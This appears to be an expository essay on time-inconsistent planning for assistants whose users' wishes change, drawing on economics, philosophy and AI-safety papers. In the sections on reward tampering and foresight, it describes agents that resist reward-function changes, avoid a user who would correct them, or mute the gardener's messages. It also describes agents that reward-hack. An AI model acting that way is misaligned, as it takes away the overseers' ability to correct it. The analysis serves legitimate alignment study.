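Other consistent weights depend on the calendar date. An agent that counts every step equally up to a fixed date and nothing afterward is consistent, because the date doesn't move. The garden example has a fixed end after step 3, so its assistant would never abandon a plan if the person's wishes stayed the same.

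The easy half of the theorem also holds for reward functions in general, but the other half depends on requiring consistency in every environment. An agent with inconsistent weights, or a gardener with changing tastes, may never face a choice that reveals the conflict.

### Always waiting one more step

An agent that counts only rewards at the present step and the next one looks ahead over a horizon that moves forward at each step. Lattimore and Hutter put such an agent in an environment where it can collect a reward once, at any step. The reward at step $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, so it is 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2.

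At step 1, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and waits again. A better reward is always one step away, so the agent never collects any.

Each of its decisions would be correct by the weights it holds at that step if it collected at the next one, as it wrongly expects to. An agent with geometric discounting also waits, but it chooses when to stop and keeps to that choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted value $0.9^t \cdot t/(t+1)$ is highest at step 3, where the agent stops and takes 3/4.

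This is the worst that can happen in that environment, yet designers routinely use agents with moving horizons. Game-playing programs, for example, often look a fixed number of moves ahead, then do the same after the next move. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency of this kind seems rare in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. People also seem to have inconsistent weights. Many prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but choose the \$100 once 30 days have passed and they can have it immediately.

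### How much a small drift can cost

Rounding errors make even a geometric agent slightly inconsistent, and one might worry that it could end up waiting forever too. Theorem 15 limits the damage. To measure how far apart two weight vectors are, Lattimore and Hutter add up their differences over the steps that both still cover:

$$D_{k,j} = \sum_{i \ge \max(k,j)} \left|d_i^k - d_i^j\right|.$$

They measure the loss by the first weights, as the gap between the best plan at step 1 and what the agent gets by replanning. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

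$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \epsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}.$$

Here $t$ is the first step from which the rest of the original best plan is worth at most $\epsilon$. If any two of the vectors differ by at most 0.001 and $t = 50$, the loss is at most $0.05 + \epsilon$, so rounding errors do little harm. A geometric agent also loses little by looking only a fixed distance ahead, if that distance is long enough, because the steps it ignores have tiny weights.

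The bound is too loose to be useful for the agent with a two-step horizon. The agent's first weights cover only steps 1 and 2, so $t = 3$, and with $\epsilon = 0$ the right-hand side is 4. No plan could be worth more than 2 by those weights, and the actual loss is 2/3.

Theorem 16 proves that no much better bound is possible. For any small number $\delta$, there are weights whose successive vectors differ by only $\delta$, and an environment in which the agent loses at least

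$$(t-2)(1-\epsilon)\,\delta,$$

for any sufficiently small $\epsilon$. This is close to the bound, which is about $t\delta$.

The construction is another case of putting things off. At each step the agent gives no weight to the present step and a weight of $\delta$ to every later step before $t$. It could start collecting a reward of almost 1 per step, but the reward it would lose by waiting has no weight, and the rewards are very slightly better if it starts at the next step. So it keeps postponing and collects only once, at the end.

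With $\delta = 0.01$ and $t = 101$, the original plan is worth almost 1 point by the first weights, but the agent ends up with about 0.01. It loses 99 percent of the planned value even though successive weight vectors differ in only one entry, by 0.01. A designer should therefore compare the total drift with the value at stake, rather than check that each change is small.

The theorems use the first weights to evaluate everything, so they favor the person's earliest wishes, as the initial-reward objective does. By that measure, the garden assistant loses all 6 points of its original plan. The theorems cover changes in how much each date matters, not changes in taste, but it seems reasonable to expect a similar result for taste. Ignoring a slow drift in someone's taste for vegetables will usually lose few points in a short episode, but ignoring a complete switch can lose many.

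### An agent with no reason to resist new instructions

Safety researchers became interested in this kind of planner because it doesn't try to tamper with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can interfere with the program that computes their reward, or with the feedback that updates it. For an agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives, rewriting this program may be the easiest way to score well.

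Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy for reward tampering to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should evaluate its possible futures by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the program to give higher scores, because it evaluates the result by the reward function it has now. This is the current-reward objective. They describe a version that ignores future changes to the reward function, called the "TI-ignoring" agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

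Under exogenous change, the assistant can't affect what the person wants. But a real assistant might affect whether it learns what the person wants, for example by avoiding a user who is about to correct it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favors rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

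An ordinary reward maximizer uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collects both. The change-ignoring agent leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds after the correction. But it may waste work by pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps and later removing them to make room for diamonds, much as the garden assistant abandons its greenhouse.

The paper's Claim 3 states the general result. A change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, meaning that it can't expect to gain reward by doing so, if two assumptions hold:

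- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function is state-based, so it scores what happens in the world and not which reward function the agent has at the time.

The agent plans as if it would choose every later action by today's reward function. Changing the reward function tomorrow wouldn't alter the future it predicts, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent the change. A planner that foresees the change may have such an incentive, because it expects tomorrow's reward function to guide tomorrow's actions.

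Both assumptions can fail. If others can inspect the agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the gardener's reward function rewarded having an assistant that still cares about vegetables, the assistant would have a reason to keep caring about them.

Because the assistant has no reason to resist changes to its reward function, it also has no reason to guard against tampering. If a stranger offered it one extra vegetable in exchange for permission to rewrite its reward function, it would count the vegetable as a gain and ignore the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between a change-ignoring and a change-foreseeing agent depends on whether it matters more that the user can change the reward function or that the agent guards it against accidents.

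An agent that accepts new instructions may have already made itself unable to carry them out. Suppose the permanent beds yield 3 vegetable points at every later step instead of 1. The change-ignoring assistant plants them at step 0, expecting 9 points. It expects to want vegetables throughout, so it isn't trying to bind itself, but at step 2 it can't grow flowers. The scores are (9, 0, 3). Everitt and colleagues contrast such agents with ones that are uncertain about future updates. Those agents plan for several possible reward functions, which may make them more careful about side effects.

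Change-ignoring agents are simpler to build in one way, because they don't have to predict how they will behave under a later reward function. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that one training method, Q-learning, tends to produce change-ignoring behavior. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterward. A related method, SARSA, uses the actions the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it seem to lead to change-foreseeing behavior.

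### Later instructions in deployed assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lets a later instruction override an earlier one at the same level of authority if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. The levels, from highest to lowest, are fixed root rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither summary mentions a change to this ordering.

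The rule has exceptions. A user's later instruction doesn't override a developer's earlier one, and the model shouldn't follow an instruction that appears to be a mistake. If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward assuming the earlier context is still relevant, using cues such as the time between messages. Old instructions can also disappear when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process. The system then cuts part of the conversation and tends to keep the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

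Within one level of authority, this is close to the current-reward objective. Alice gave both instructions as a user, so the assistant should order the fast food, unless a higher-level rule applies or the assistant has reason to think she made a mistake.

Alice's request for refusals would carry more weight in a developer's message. If the maker of a health app instructs the model to refuse fast-food orders, the user can't cancel that instruction from the chat. OpenAI also allows for developers who use their own applications, so Alice could in principle write the refusal rule as a developer and be subject to it later as a user. Her earlier wishes would then take priority over her later ones, at least until she edited the developer's message.

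*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. But some of its guidance limits what a later instruction can change. Operators, the businesses and individuals who build on Claude, can stop users from changing certain behaviors, such as the language Claude answers in. Claude should also be more careful with requests to unlock behavior it would normally avoid than with requests to be more cautious, so it may be harder to loosen a restriction later than to add one.

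Requests to stop are a special case. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop an action, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, though it may say so. Askell and colleagues reason that stopping rarely does harm, while the ability to stop an AI system is an important safety mechanism. That ability is also what makes the change-ignoring planner attractive, though Anthropic asks for it directly instead of deriving it from how the agent plans.

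The constitution also gives earlier wishes some weight when a user asks for something now. Someone who asks for code usually just wants the code, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude should consider the person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and should respect their right to make decisions about their life. In Alice's case these considerations conflict.

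Rules about which instruction takes priority don't settle how an assistant should plan before the later instruction arrives. An agent could follow every new instruction promptly and still leave projects half-finished. Guidance on long tasks can reduce this waste. Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked its agents to agree with the user on permitted actions, subgoals and costs, and to prefer reversible approaches. An assistant that followed this guidance would ask before starting the greenhouse and would hesitate to plant the permanent beds, even if it planned as though the gardener would always want vegetables.

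## Planning by today's wishes while foreseeing that they will change

A change-foreseeing planner has the same objective as a change-ignoring planner, but it accounts for the fact that its choice at the next step will serve the wishes the person holds then. It therefore plans around its own later choices as it would around someone else's.

This amounts to a game with one player per step. The player at step $t$ chooses only the action at that step, and chooses it by the reward function the person holds at that step. Write $\pi_t(s,\theta)$ for the action this player takes in state $s$ when the person's state of mind is $\theta$. An earlier player, who acted when the state of mind was $\phi$, can calculate what the episode from step $t$ onward is worth by its own reward function:

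$$W_t^{\phi}(s,\theta) = \sum_{s',\,\theta'} \mathcal{T}_S(s' \mid s,\theta,a)\,\mathcal{T}_\Theta(\theta' \mid \theta)\,\big[R_\phi(s,a,s') + W_{t+1}^{\phi}(s',\theta')\big], \qquad a = \pi_t(s,\theta).$$

The later player chooses the action $a$, but the earlier player evaluates it using their own reward function $R_\phi$. Each player picks the action with the highest expected value of $R_\theta(s,a,s') + W_{t+1}^{\theta}(s',\theta')$. The last player has no successors to predict, so the calculation starts with that player and works backward.

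### The assistant plants the beds

| Step | The person wants | What the actions are worth by that wish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | flowers | Flowers 1, anything else 0 | Grow flowers |
| 2 | flowers | Flowers 2, vegetables 1, finishing the greenhouse 0 | Grow flowers |
| 1 | vegetables | Beds 2, vegetables 1, greenhouse 0 | Plant the beds |
| 0 | vegetables | Beds 3, vegetables 3, greenhouse 2 | Plant the beds, or grow vegetables |

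The rows for steps 2 and 3 assume that nobody has planted the beds yet. At step 1, growing vegetables is worth only 1 point, because the player at step 2 will switch to flowers. Work on the greenhouse is worth nothing, because that player will abandon it. Planting the beds is worth 2 points, because no later player can dig them up.

Two plans tie at step 0. The assistant can plant the beds immediately, or it can grow vegetables once and leave the planting to step 1. Both score (3, 0, 1), and the person gets no flowers in either.

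An initial-reward assistant builds the greenhouse instead and scores (6, 0, 0), because it knows its later choices will still serve the vegetable reward. The change-foreseeing assistant expects its later choices to serve a different reward, so it settles for a smaller harvest that those choices can't affect.

Removing the beds from the example changes its behavior completely:

| Assistant | With the beds available | Without them |
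|---|---|---|
| Initial-reward | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Change-ignoring | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Change-foreseeing | (3, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 4) |
| Real-time | (2, 2, 4) | (2, 2, 4) |

Without the beds, foresight only helps. The assistant foresees that it would never finish the greenhouse, doesn't start it, and does as well as the real-time assistant. With the beds, the assistant with foresight has a lower real-time total than the change-ignoring assistant, which grows flowers at the end.

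Even beds that yield only 0.6 points a step can leave the person worse off. The assistant grows vegetables at step 0 and plants the beds at step 1, which scores (2.2, 0, 1). Growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice would have scored (2, 2, 4), so the person loses 3 real-time points for a gain of 0.2 by the vegetable reward.

### Precommitment and consistent planning

Precommitment is one of two strategies Strotz describes for a consumer who, unlike the spendthrift, foresees wanting to change their plans. The consumer rules out later options or arranges a penalty for taking them. Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve installments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He explains savings plans with poor returns in the same way, and suggests that some people join the army or marry to commit themselves. He expects them to regret it later, at least for a moment,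 since otherwise the commitment would have had no purpose.

A person who can't bind himself can use consistent planning, which means giving up on the ideal plan and choosing the best one "among those that he will actually follow". The assistant precommits by planting the beds, or uses consistent planning if there are none to plant.

Foreseeing a change doesn't always alter what someone does. Take again the consumer with \$110 and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, who spends \$60 in 1956 and then splits the rest two to one instead of three to two as planned. Now suppose they foresee the revision. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, leaving $x$ dollars for the last two years is worth

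$$\tfrac12 \ln\!\big(\tfrac23 x\big) + \tfrac13 \ln\!\big(\tfrac13 x\big) = \tfrac56 \ln x + \text{constant}.$$

The 1957 revision changes only the constant, so the best amount to spend in 1956 is still \$60. The consumer would pay about 48 cents in 1956 to have the original plan enforced, but if nobody sells that service, foreseeing the revision does not change what the consumer does.

In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) credit the economist Robert Pollak with observing in 1968 that the two kinds of planner always agree when satisfaction is logarithmic, and they find broader conditions for agreement. In these cases, an observer could also mistake either planner for someone whose tastes never change. For example, someone with fixed weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would also spend \$60, \$33 and \$17.

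Pollak's logarithmic case also exposed an error in Strotz's paper, which had concluded that a consistent planner would act like someone who discounts exponentially at the rate that applies to the very near future. In Pollak's case, the consistent plan is generally different.

### Paying for options

Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are also willing to pay for options that leave them more choice later.

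Uncertainty also makes the garden assistant less inclined to commit, here because it will finish the greenhouse only if the person doesn't switch to flowers. Suppose the switch happens at step 2 with probability $p$. Measured by the vegetable reward, starting on the greenhouse is worth $6(1-p)$ points, growing vegetables is worth $4 - 2p$, and planting the beds is worth 3 whatever happens. All three are worth 3 points when $p = 1/2$. The assistant starts on the greenhouse if a switch is less likely than that, and plants the beds if it is more likely.

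When the assistant leaves the beds unplanted, it is betting that the person will keep wanting vegetables. It isn't keeping flowers available in case the person wants them later, because the vegetable reward gives no value to being able to grow flowers. An assistant would sacrifice anything to keep that option only if it gave some weight to wishes the person doesn't hold yet, or was unsure what the person wants now.

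### A game between the steps

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the game with an agent that can take a reward of 4 immediately or move on and choose again at step 2. When it plans at step 1, it gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. When it plans at step 2, it gives step 2 a weight of 3 and step 3 a weight of 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
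| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no longer available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The player at step 1 most prefers the last row, which is worth 9 to it. But if it moves on, the player at step 2 will choose the middle row, which is worth only 5 to the player at step 1. So the player at step 1 takes the guaranteed 8. An agent that ignores the change in wishes would move on, expecting 9, and get 5.

The policy that takes the 8 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that no player can do better by changing its own action, given what the others will do, in any situation the game could reach, including those it never does. The players could therefore agree on the policy in advance, and none would later have a reason to break the agreement.

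For the consumer with \$110, this was equivalent to ordinary maximization with a suitable set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 21 shows that it isn't always. Their proof uses a second version of the example, in which the middle row gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 3, 0. The player at step 2 now prefers the last row, so the player at step 1 moves on and gets its 9. Chance decides which version the agent faces, and the equilibrium policy takes the 4 in the first version and refuses it in the second. An agent that maximized a single weighted sum would compare "4, 0, 0" with "1, 1, 3" in the same way both times, so it couldn't choose differently between them unless it was exactly indifferent.

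The agent doesn't end up with the middle row in either version, but making that row worse changes what it does. The player at step 1 would even give up some reward to have the row removed.

### What a choice of menu reveals

*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) uses this willingness to pay as evidence of what people expect to do. It starts with choices between menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later. Extra options do no harm to someone with fixed tastes. If menu $x$ is better than menu $y$, then the combined menu $x \cup y$ is exactly as good as $x$. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this condition with a weaker axiom, "No Compromise", which requires only that the combined menu be exactly as good as one of the two.

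Under this axiom, a person may prefer $x$ to $x \cup y$, which means they expect to choose something from $y$ if they can. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies the axiom if and only if it fits a generalized version of Strotz's model. An observer can use a person's choices today to learn what that person expects to do later.

The two kinds of planner respond differently to such a test. At step 1, a change-foreseeing assistant would give up points to remove the option of growing flowers later. A change-ignoring assistant wouldn't, because it doesn't expect to use that option. It would, however, object to losing the option of growing vegetables at step 2, which it won't end up using. Gul and Pesendorfer's condition for correct expectations rules out this mistake by requiring that removing options the person won't choose doesn't change how good the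 menu seems today.

However, Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a person whose tastes stay the same may also prefer a smaller menu, because they find some options too tempting to resist when they are available. A commitment leaves this person better off at every stage, whereas if tastes do change, it helps the earlier self at the later self's expense. Alice's request to block fast food seems closer to temptation, and the gardener's new love of flowers to a change of taste. An assistant that knew only which menus they chose couldn't tell these cases apart.

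### Whether there is a solution, and whether there is only one

Backward induction always finds an equilibrium when the episode is finite and each player has finitely many actions. It doesn't work for an endless episode, which has no last player to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove (Theorem 18) that at least one equilibrium policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero as time goes on.

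The proof sets all rewards after some step to zero, which gives a finite game with an equilibrium, and then moves that step later and later. Some subsequence of the resulting equilibrium policies converges, meaning that its members agree on more and more of the early steps. Its limit is an equilibrium of the endless game.

Limiting the number of actions matters, as Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973. In Gul and Pesendorfer's version of their example, a consumer lives for four periods and always counts later consumption at half weight. In period 1, the consumer picks a number $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$. In period 2, there are two possibilities:

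- Consume 0.4, which guarantees 1 in each of the last two periods.
- Consume 1, which leaves a choice in period 3 between $\gamma$ immediately and 1 in period 4.

In period 3, the consumer will take $\gamma$ immediately if it is above 0.5. To avoid this, the consumer in period 2 takes the guarantee whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and otherwise consumes 1. By the period 1 weights, the whole plan is worth $2.2 - \gamma$ with the guarantee and $2 - \gamma$ without it. So the consumer wants the smallest $\gamma$ above 0.5, but no such number exists, because there is always a slightly smaller one that is still above 0.5.

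Peleg and Yaari solved the problem by letting later behavior depend on which choices the consumer had faced, as well as on past consumption. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this often makes behavior change abruptly. A computer program chooses from a finite list, so it would take the smallest listed number above 0.5. But that number would depend on how finely the designer had divided the range.

Where equilibria exist, there may be several. Lattimore and Hutter's Example 19 again uses the agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward of $t/(t+1)$ once, at any step $t$. The change-ignoring agent waits forever. With foresight, a player waits if it expects the next player to collect, since the reward will be slightly larger. It collects if it expects the next player to wait, since it doesn't count rewards after that.

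This leaves exactly two equilibria. In one, the players at odd steps would collect, so the agent takes 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the players at even steps would collect, so the agent takes 2/3 at step 2. The player at step 1 would prefer the second equilibrium and, because it moves first, could select it by waiting. Both are far better than waiting forever. But Lattimore and Hutter think that such ties between equilibria are another reason to avoid inconsistent weights, and they found surprisingly little research on how the players would settle on one. Selden and Wei similarly note that, for consumers, the plan without foresight is always unique under their assumptions, but the plan with foresight may not be.

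### Preserving a reward function

Foresight also gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their reward functions so that their future actions keep serving their present goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the agent taking later changes to its reward function into account. They call such an agent "TI-considering".

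According to their Claim 2, the only instrumental goal a change-foreseeing agent may have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. Like the result for change-ignoring agents, this claim requires the reward function to be private and state-based. It also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

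"Preserve" has a fairly weak meaning here. The agent accepts any change to its reward function as long as the later policies that are best under the new function would also be best under the present one.

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the change-foreseeing agent avoids the tiles that would alter its reward function, as the designers want. But it also avoids the user, who would correct its mistaken preference for rocks, and it keeps collecting rocks.

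### When the agent can't prevent the change

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can have an instrumental goal to cause something only if it can cause it. When a person's wishes change for reasons the assistant can't influence, the assistant therefore can't have an instrumental goal to preserve them. This rules out the most troubling behavior, manipulating the person to keep their wishes fixed.

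The assistant can still affect the situation in which it will make later choices. It can't stop the gardener from coming to love flowers, but it can keep this change from affecting the garden. The permanent beds do this by removing later options.

Using up resources early has a similar effect. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest divides the income from an estate and then dies, and the next brother takes over. The current head can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can be especially generous to his favorites now because he knows they will be out of favor later.

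Suppose the garden has no beds or greenhouse, but the assistant has a sack of fertilizer that adds 3 points if used at step 1 or 5 points if used at step 3. The change-foreseeing assistant uses it on the vegetables at step 1 and scores (5, 2, 7). The change-ignoring assistant saves it for step 3, when it expects to grow vegetables but ends up growing flowers, and scores (2, 7, 9). The real-time assistant would do the same, so the person is better off here with an assistant that has no foresight.

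A real assistant may also be able to keep itself from hearing about the change. Suppose it switches to the flower reward only when the gardener tells it to, and at step 0 it can mute the gardener's messages for the rest of the episode. A change-foreseeing assistant would mute them, finish the greenhouse and score (6, 0, 0). It would then act exactly like an initial-reward assistant, although its designer built it to follow the gardener's current wishes. I think this is the strongest reason not to combine foresight with the current-reward objective, because it applies even if the assistant has no influence over the person.

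### A learning agent that checks its own updates

Researchers have also used this kind of foresight to try to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that predicts how learning from a new experience would change its behavior, and judges the change by its current values.

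The agent stores a record of each step, including the reward, and trains on the stored records. When a new reward differs enough from what its reward model predicted, it simulates two futures. It trains one copy of itself with the new record and another without it, for the same number of updates. It then scores the behavior of each copy over $n$ steps by

$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

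where $R_\psi$ is its current reward model and $Q_\theta$ is its current estimate of the value of everything after that. (Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of a neural network, not a state of mind.) The agent keeps the record only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true values, accepting a record can make the predicted behavior worse by at most $2\epsilon$.

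Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with 10 runs of each. In one grid world, the agent is meant to push a box upward, but it can earn a spurious 5 points by stepping on a cell that moves the box down. One robot, an arm that is meant to reach for a target, can earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The ordinary learning agents exploited flaws like these. With the check, agents did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward in all seven cases. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

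The agent has to look far enough ahead. Comparing its behavior before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because its behavior changed only once it had begun to value the hack, and by then it approved of the hack under its current values.

A simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the initial training and drops the check, did nearly as well. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in a grid world where a supervisor is sometimes absent, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. Both methods depend on early experience that contains no hacking. When the agent had no such training in the box task, the check gave no protection.

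Opryshko and colleagues assume that the true goal stays fixed, unlike the gardener's. Under that assumption, a reward that pulls the agent away from its current values is probably an error. But their check can't distinguish a corrupted reward from a sincere change of mind. If the gardener started rewarding flowers, the copy trained on the new ratings would grow more flowers, the old reward model would score that copy lower, and the agent would probably discard the ratings.

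## Combining the person's earlier and later reward functions

The simplest aggregate objective is a weighted sum. In the garden example, the designer picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the assistant maximizes

$$w \times \text{vegetable total} \;+\; (1-w) \times \text{flower total}.$$

A weight of 1 gives the initial-reward objective, and a weight of 0 gives the final-reward objective. No weight in between produces an intermediate plan, such as growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice.

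| Plan | Scores | Weighted sum | At $w=0.3$ | At $w=0.4$ | At $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the greenhouse | (6, 0, 0) | $6w$ | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Grow flowers at every step | (0, 4, 2) | $4(1-w)$ | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Grow vegetables twice, then flowers twice | (2, 2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the weight is below 0.4, the assistant grows only flowers, and when it is above 0.4, the assistant builds the greenhouse. At exactly 0.4 both plans score 2.4, while the even split scores only 2, so the assistant never chooses the split at any weight. Even if the split scored 2.5 under both reward functions, the assistant would choose it only for weights between 0.375 and about 0.417.

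A lottery shows why the split never has the highest weighted sum. Suppose the assistant builds the greenhouse with probability 0.4 and otherwise grows flowers throughout. The expected vegetable total is $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$, and the expected flower total is $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, so the lottery scores higher than the split under both reward functions. The lottery's weighted sum is an average of the sums for its two outcomes, so at least one of those outcomes must also beat the split, whatever the weight. But the lottery has an expected real-time total of only 1.2, against 4 for the split. It is also a poor compromise, because the total under one of the reward functions is always 0.

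The weighted sum also ignores timing. Growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice scores (2, 2, 4), and growing flowers twice and then vegetables twice scores (2, 2, 0). The two plans tie at every weight, although the second gives the person the wrong thing at every step. They tie because the weighted sum is a single fixed reward function, which gives $w$ points for vegetables and $1-w$ for flowers no matter when they are grown. A fixed reward function does make the assistant time-consistent, so it never leaves a greenhouse half built.

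A designer who cares about timing can add the real-time total with its own weight, $\lambda$. At $w = 0.5$, the greenhouse scores 3, growing only flowers scores $2 + 2\lambda$, and the even split scores $2 + 4\lambda$. The split scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 1/4, but the designer now has to justify both $w$ and $\lambda$.

### Averaging over a person's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which Oxford University Press published at the end of 2019, treats a person as a group whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group by choosing the option $a$ with the highest value of

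$$V(a) = \sum_s P_a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a).$$

Here $s$ is one way things could go, including how the person's values develop, and $P_a(s)$ is the probability the person now assigns to $s$ if they choose $a$. $U_{s,i}(a)$ is how much the self at time $i$ values that whole outcome. The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 for each $s$. Pettigrew averages only the values and takes the probabilities from the present self, who has presumably already learned from the past selves.

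In the garden example, the person has four selves, one for each step, and two of them want vegetables. Weighting the selves equally gives $w = 0.5$, so the assistant builds the greenhouse.

Pettigrew defends averaging on the principle that a compromise shouldn't be further than necessary from the views it combines. Each self's scores can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. If a compromise isn't a weighted average of these points, some other compromise is closer to all of them, whereas replacing a weighted average with any other compromise increases the distance to at least one of them.

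Applied to three of the garden plans, the argument rules out the real-time totals as a compromise:

| Scored by | Greenhouse | Only flowers | Even split | Distance from the vegetable scores | Distance from the flower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable reward | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Flower reward | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Real-time total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.2$ | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

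The weighted sum is closer to both. But someone who favors the real-time objective can reply that it deliberately leaves out the vegetable lover's opinion of steps 2 and 3, and was never meant as a compromise between two evaluations of the whole episode. The argument is about how to combine such evaluations once a designer has decided that they should all count.

It also depends on measuring straight-line distance, by adding up squared differences. Pettigrew derives this from five conditions, and the one that requires squares is about swapping scores. Suppose Anya scores archery, badminton, curling and darts at 10, 7, 4 and 1, while Ben scores them at 8, 4, 6 and 2. Swapping Anya's scores for archery and badminton makes her disagree with Ben about which is better, and so does swapping her scores for curling and darts. In both pairs her scores are 3 apart and his are 4 apart, so Pettigrew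 thinks both swaps should move her equally far from him. Each swap adds 24 to the sum of squared differences, whereas with plain differences the first swap adds 2 and the second adds 4.

Someone who doesn't share that intuition about swaps has less reason to accept the theorem. Pettigrew also concedes that no way of combining judgments has every attractive property, so anyone who defends averaging must show that the properties it lacks matter less.

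One objection is that the answer can depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. Suppose a prospective parent will always value being Sophie's parent at 2 points and not being her parent at 1, so adopting is the better choice. Now suppose the outcomes also specify whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent will come to prize whichever they think more likely and dread the other. With Pettigrew's numbers, the average value of adopting falls to 0, and not adopting becomes the better choice. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will ever care about. The problem doesn't come up when the person knows how their values will develop and expects to learn nothing new, as in the garden example.

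### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on the weights, but he suggests reasons for giving some selves more weight than others, mostly based on how closely they are connected to the present self. A person might favor selves who share their memories and beliefs, or whose values are similar to their present ones. He rejects a requirement of equal weights because it would alienate people from their decisions. Under that requirement, a self fifty years away with whom someone has little in common would count as much as the self making the choice.

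But if the present self gets extra weight, the weights shift as time passes. Suppose the garden assistant gives weight $c$ to the reward function the person holds now and $1-c$ to the other one, and plans again at every step without anticipating the shift. At step 0 it starts on the greenhouse if $c$ is above 0.4. At step 2, finishing the greenhouse is worth $6(1-c)$ and growing flowers twice is worth $2c$, so it finishes if $c$ is below 0.75. With $c = 0.7$ it finishes the greenhouse and scores (6, 0, 0). With $c = 0.8$ it abandons the greenhouse and scores (0, 2, 2), like the change-ignoring planner. Giving the old wishes a moderate weight keeps the assistant from abandoning the greenhouse halfway, but the person still gets a greenhouse they no longer want.

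Critics of shifting preferences point out that they can cost a person money for nothing. Someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon might pay for a *Hamilton* ticket and later pay again to swap it for an *In the Heights* ticket that was free from the start. Pettigrew accepts that his theory allows this but denies that it is irrational. A person who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid the loss. But if they had to choose in the morning and couldn't swap, they would see the show that the original morning self liked less. No fixed set of preferences does better than the shifting ones in every situation by the standards of both selves.

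This reply is less reassuring for an assistant that runs long projects, because the assistant will often have the opportunity to abandon them, and its designer can foresee the waste.

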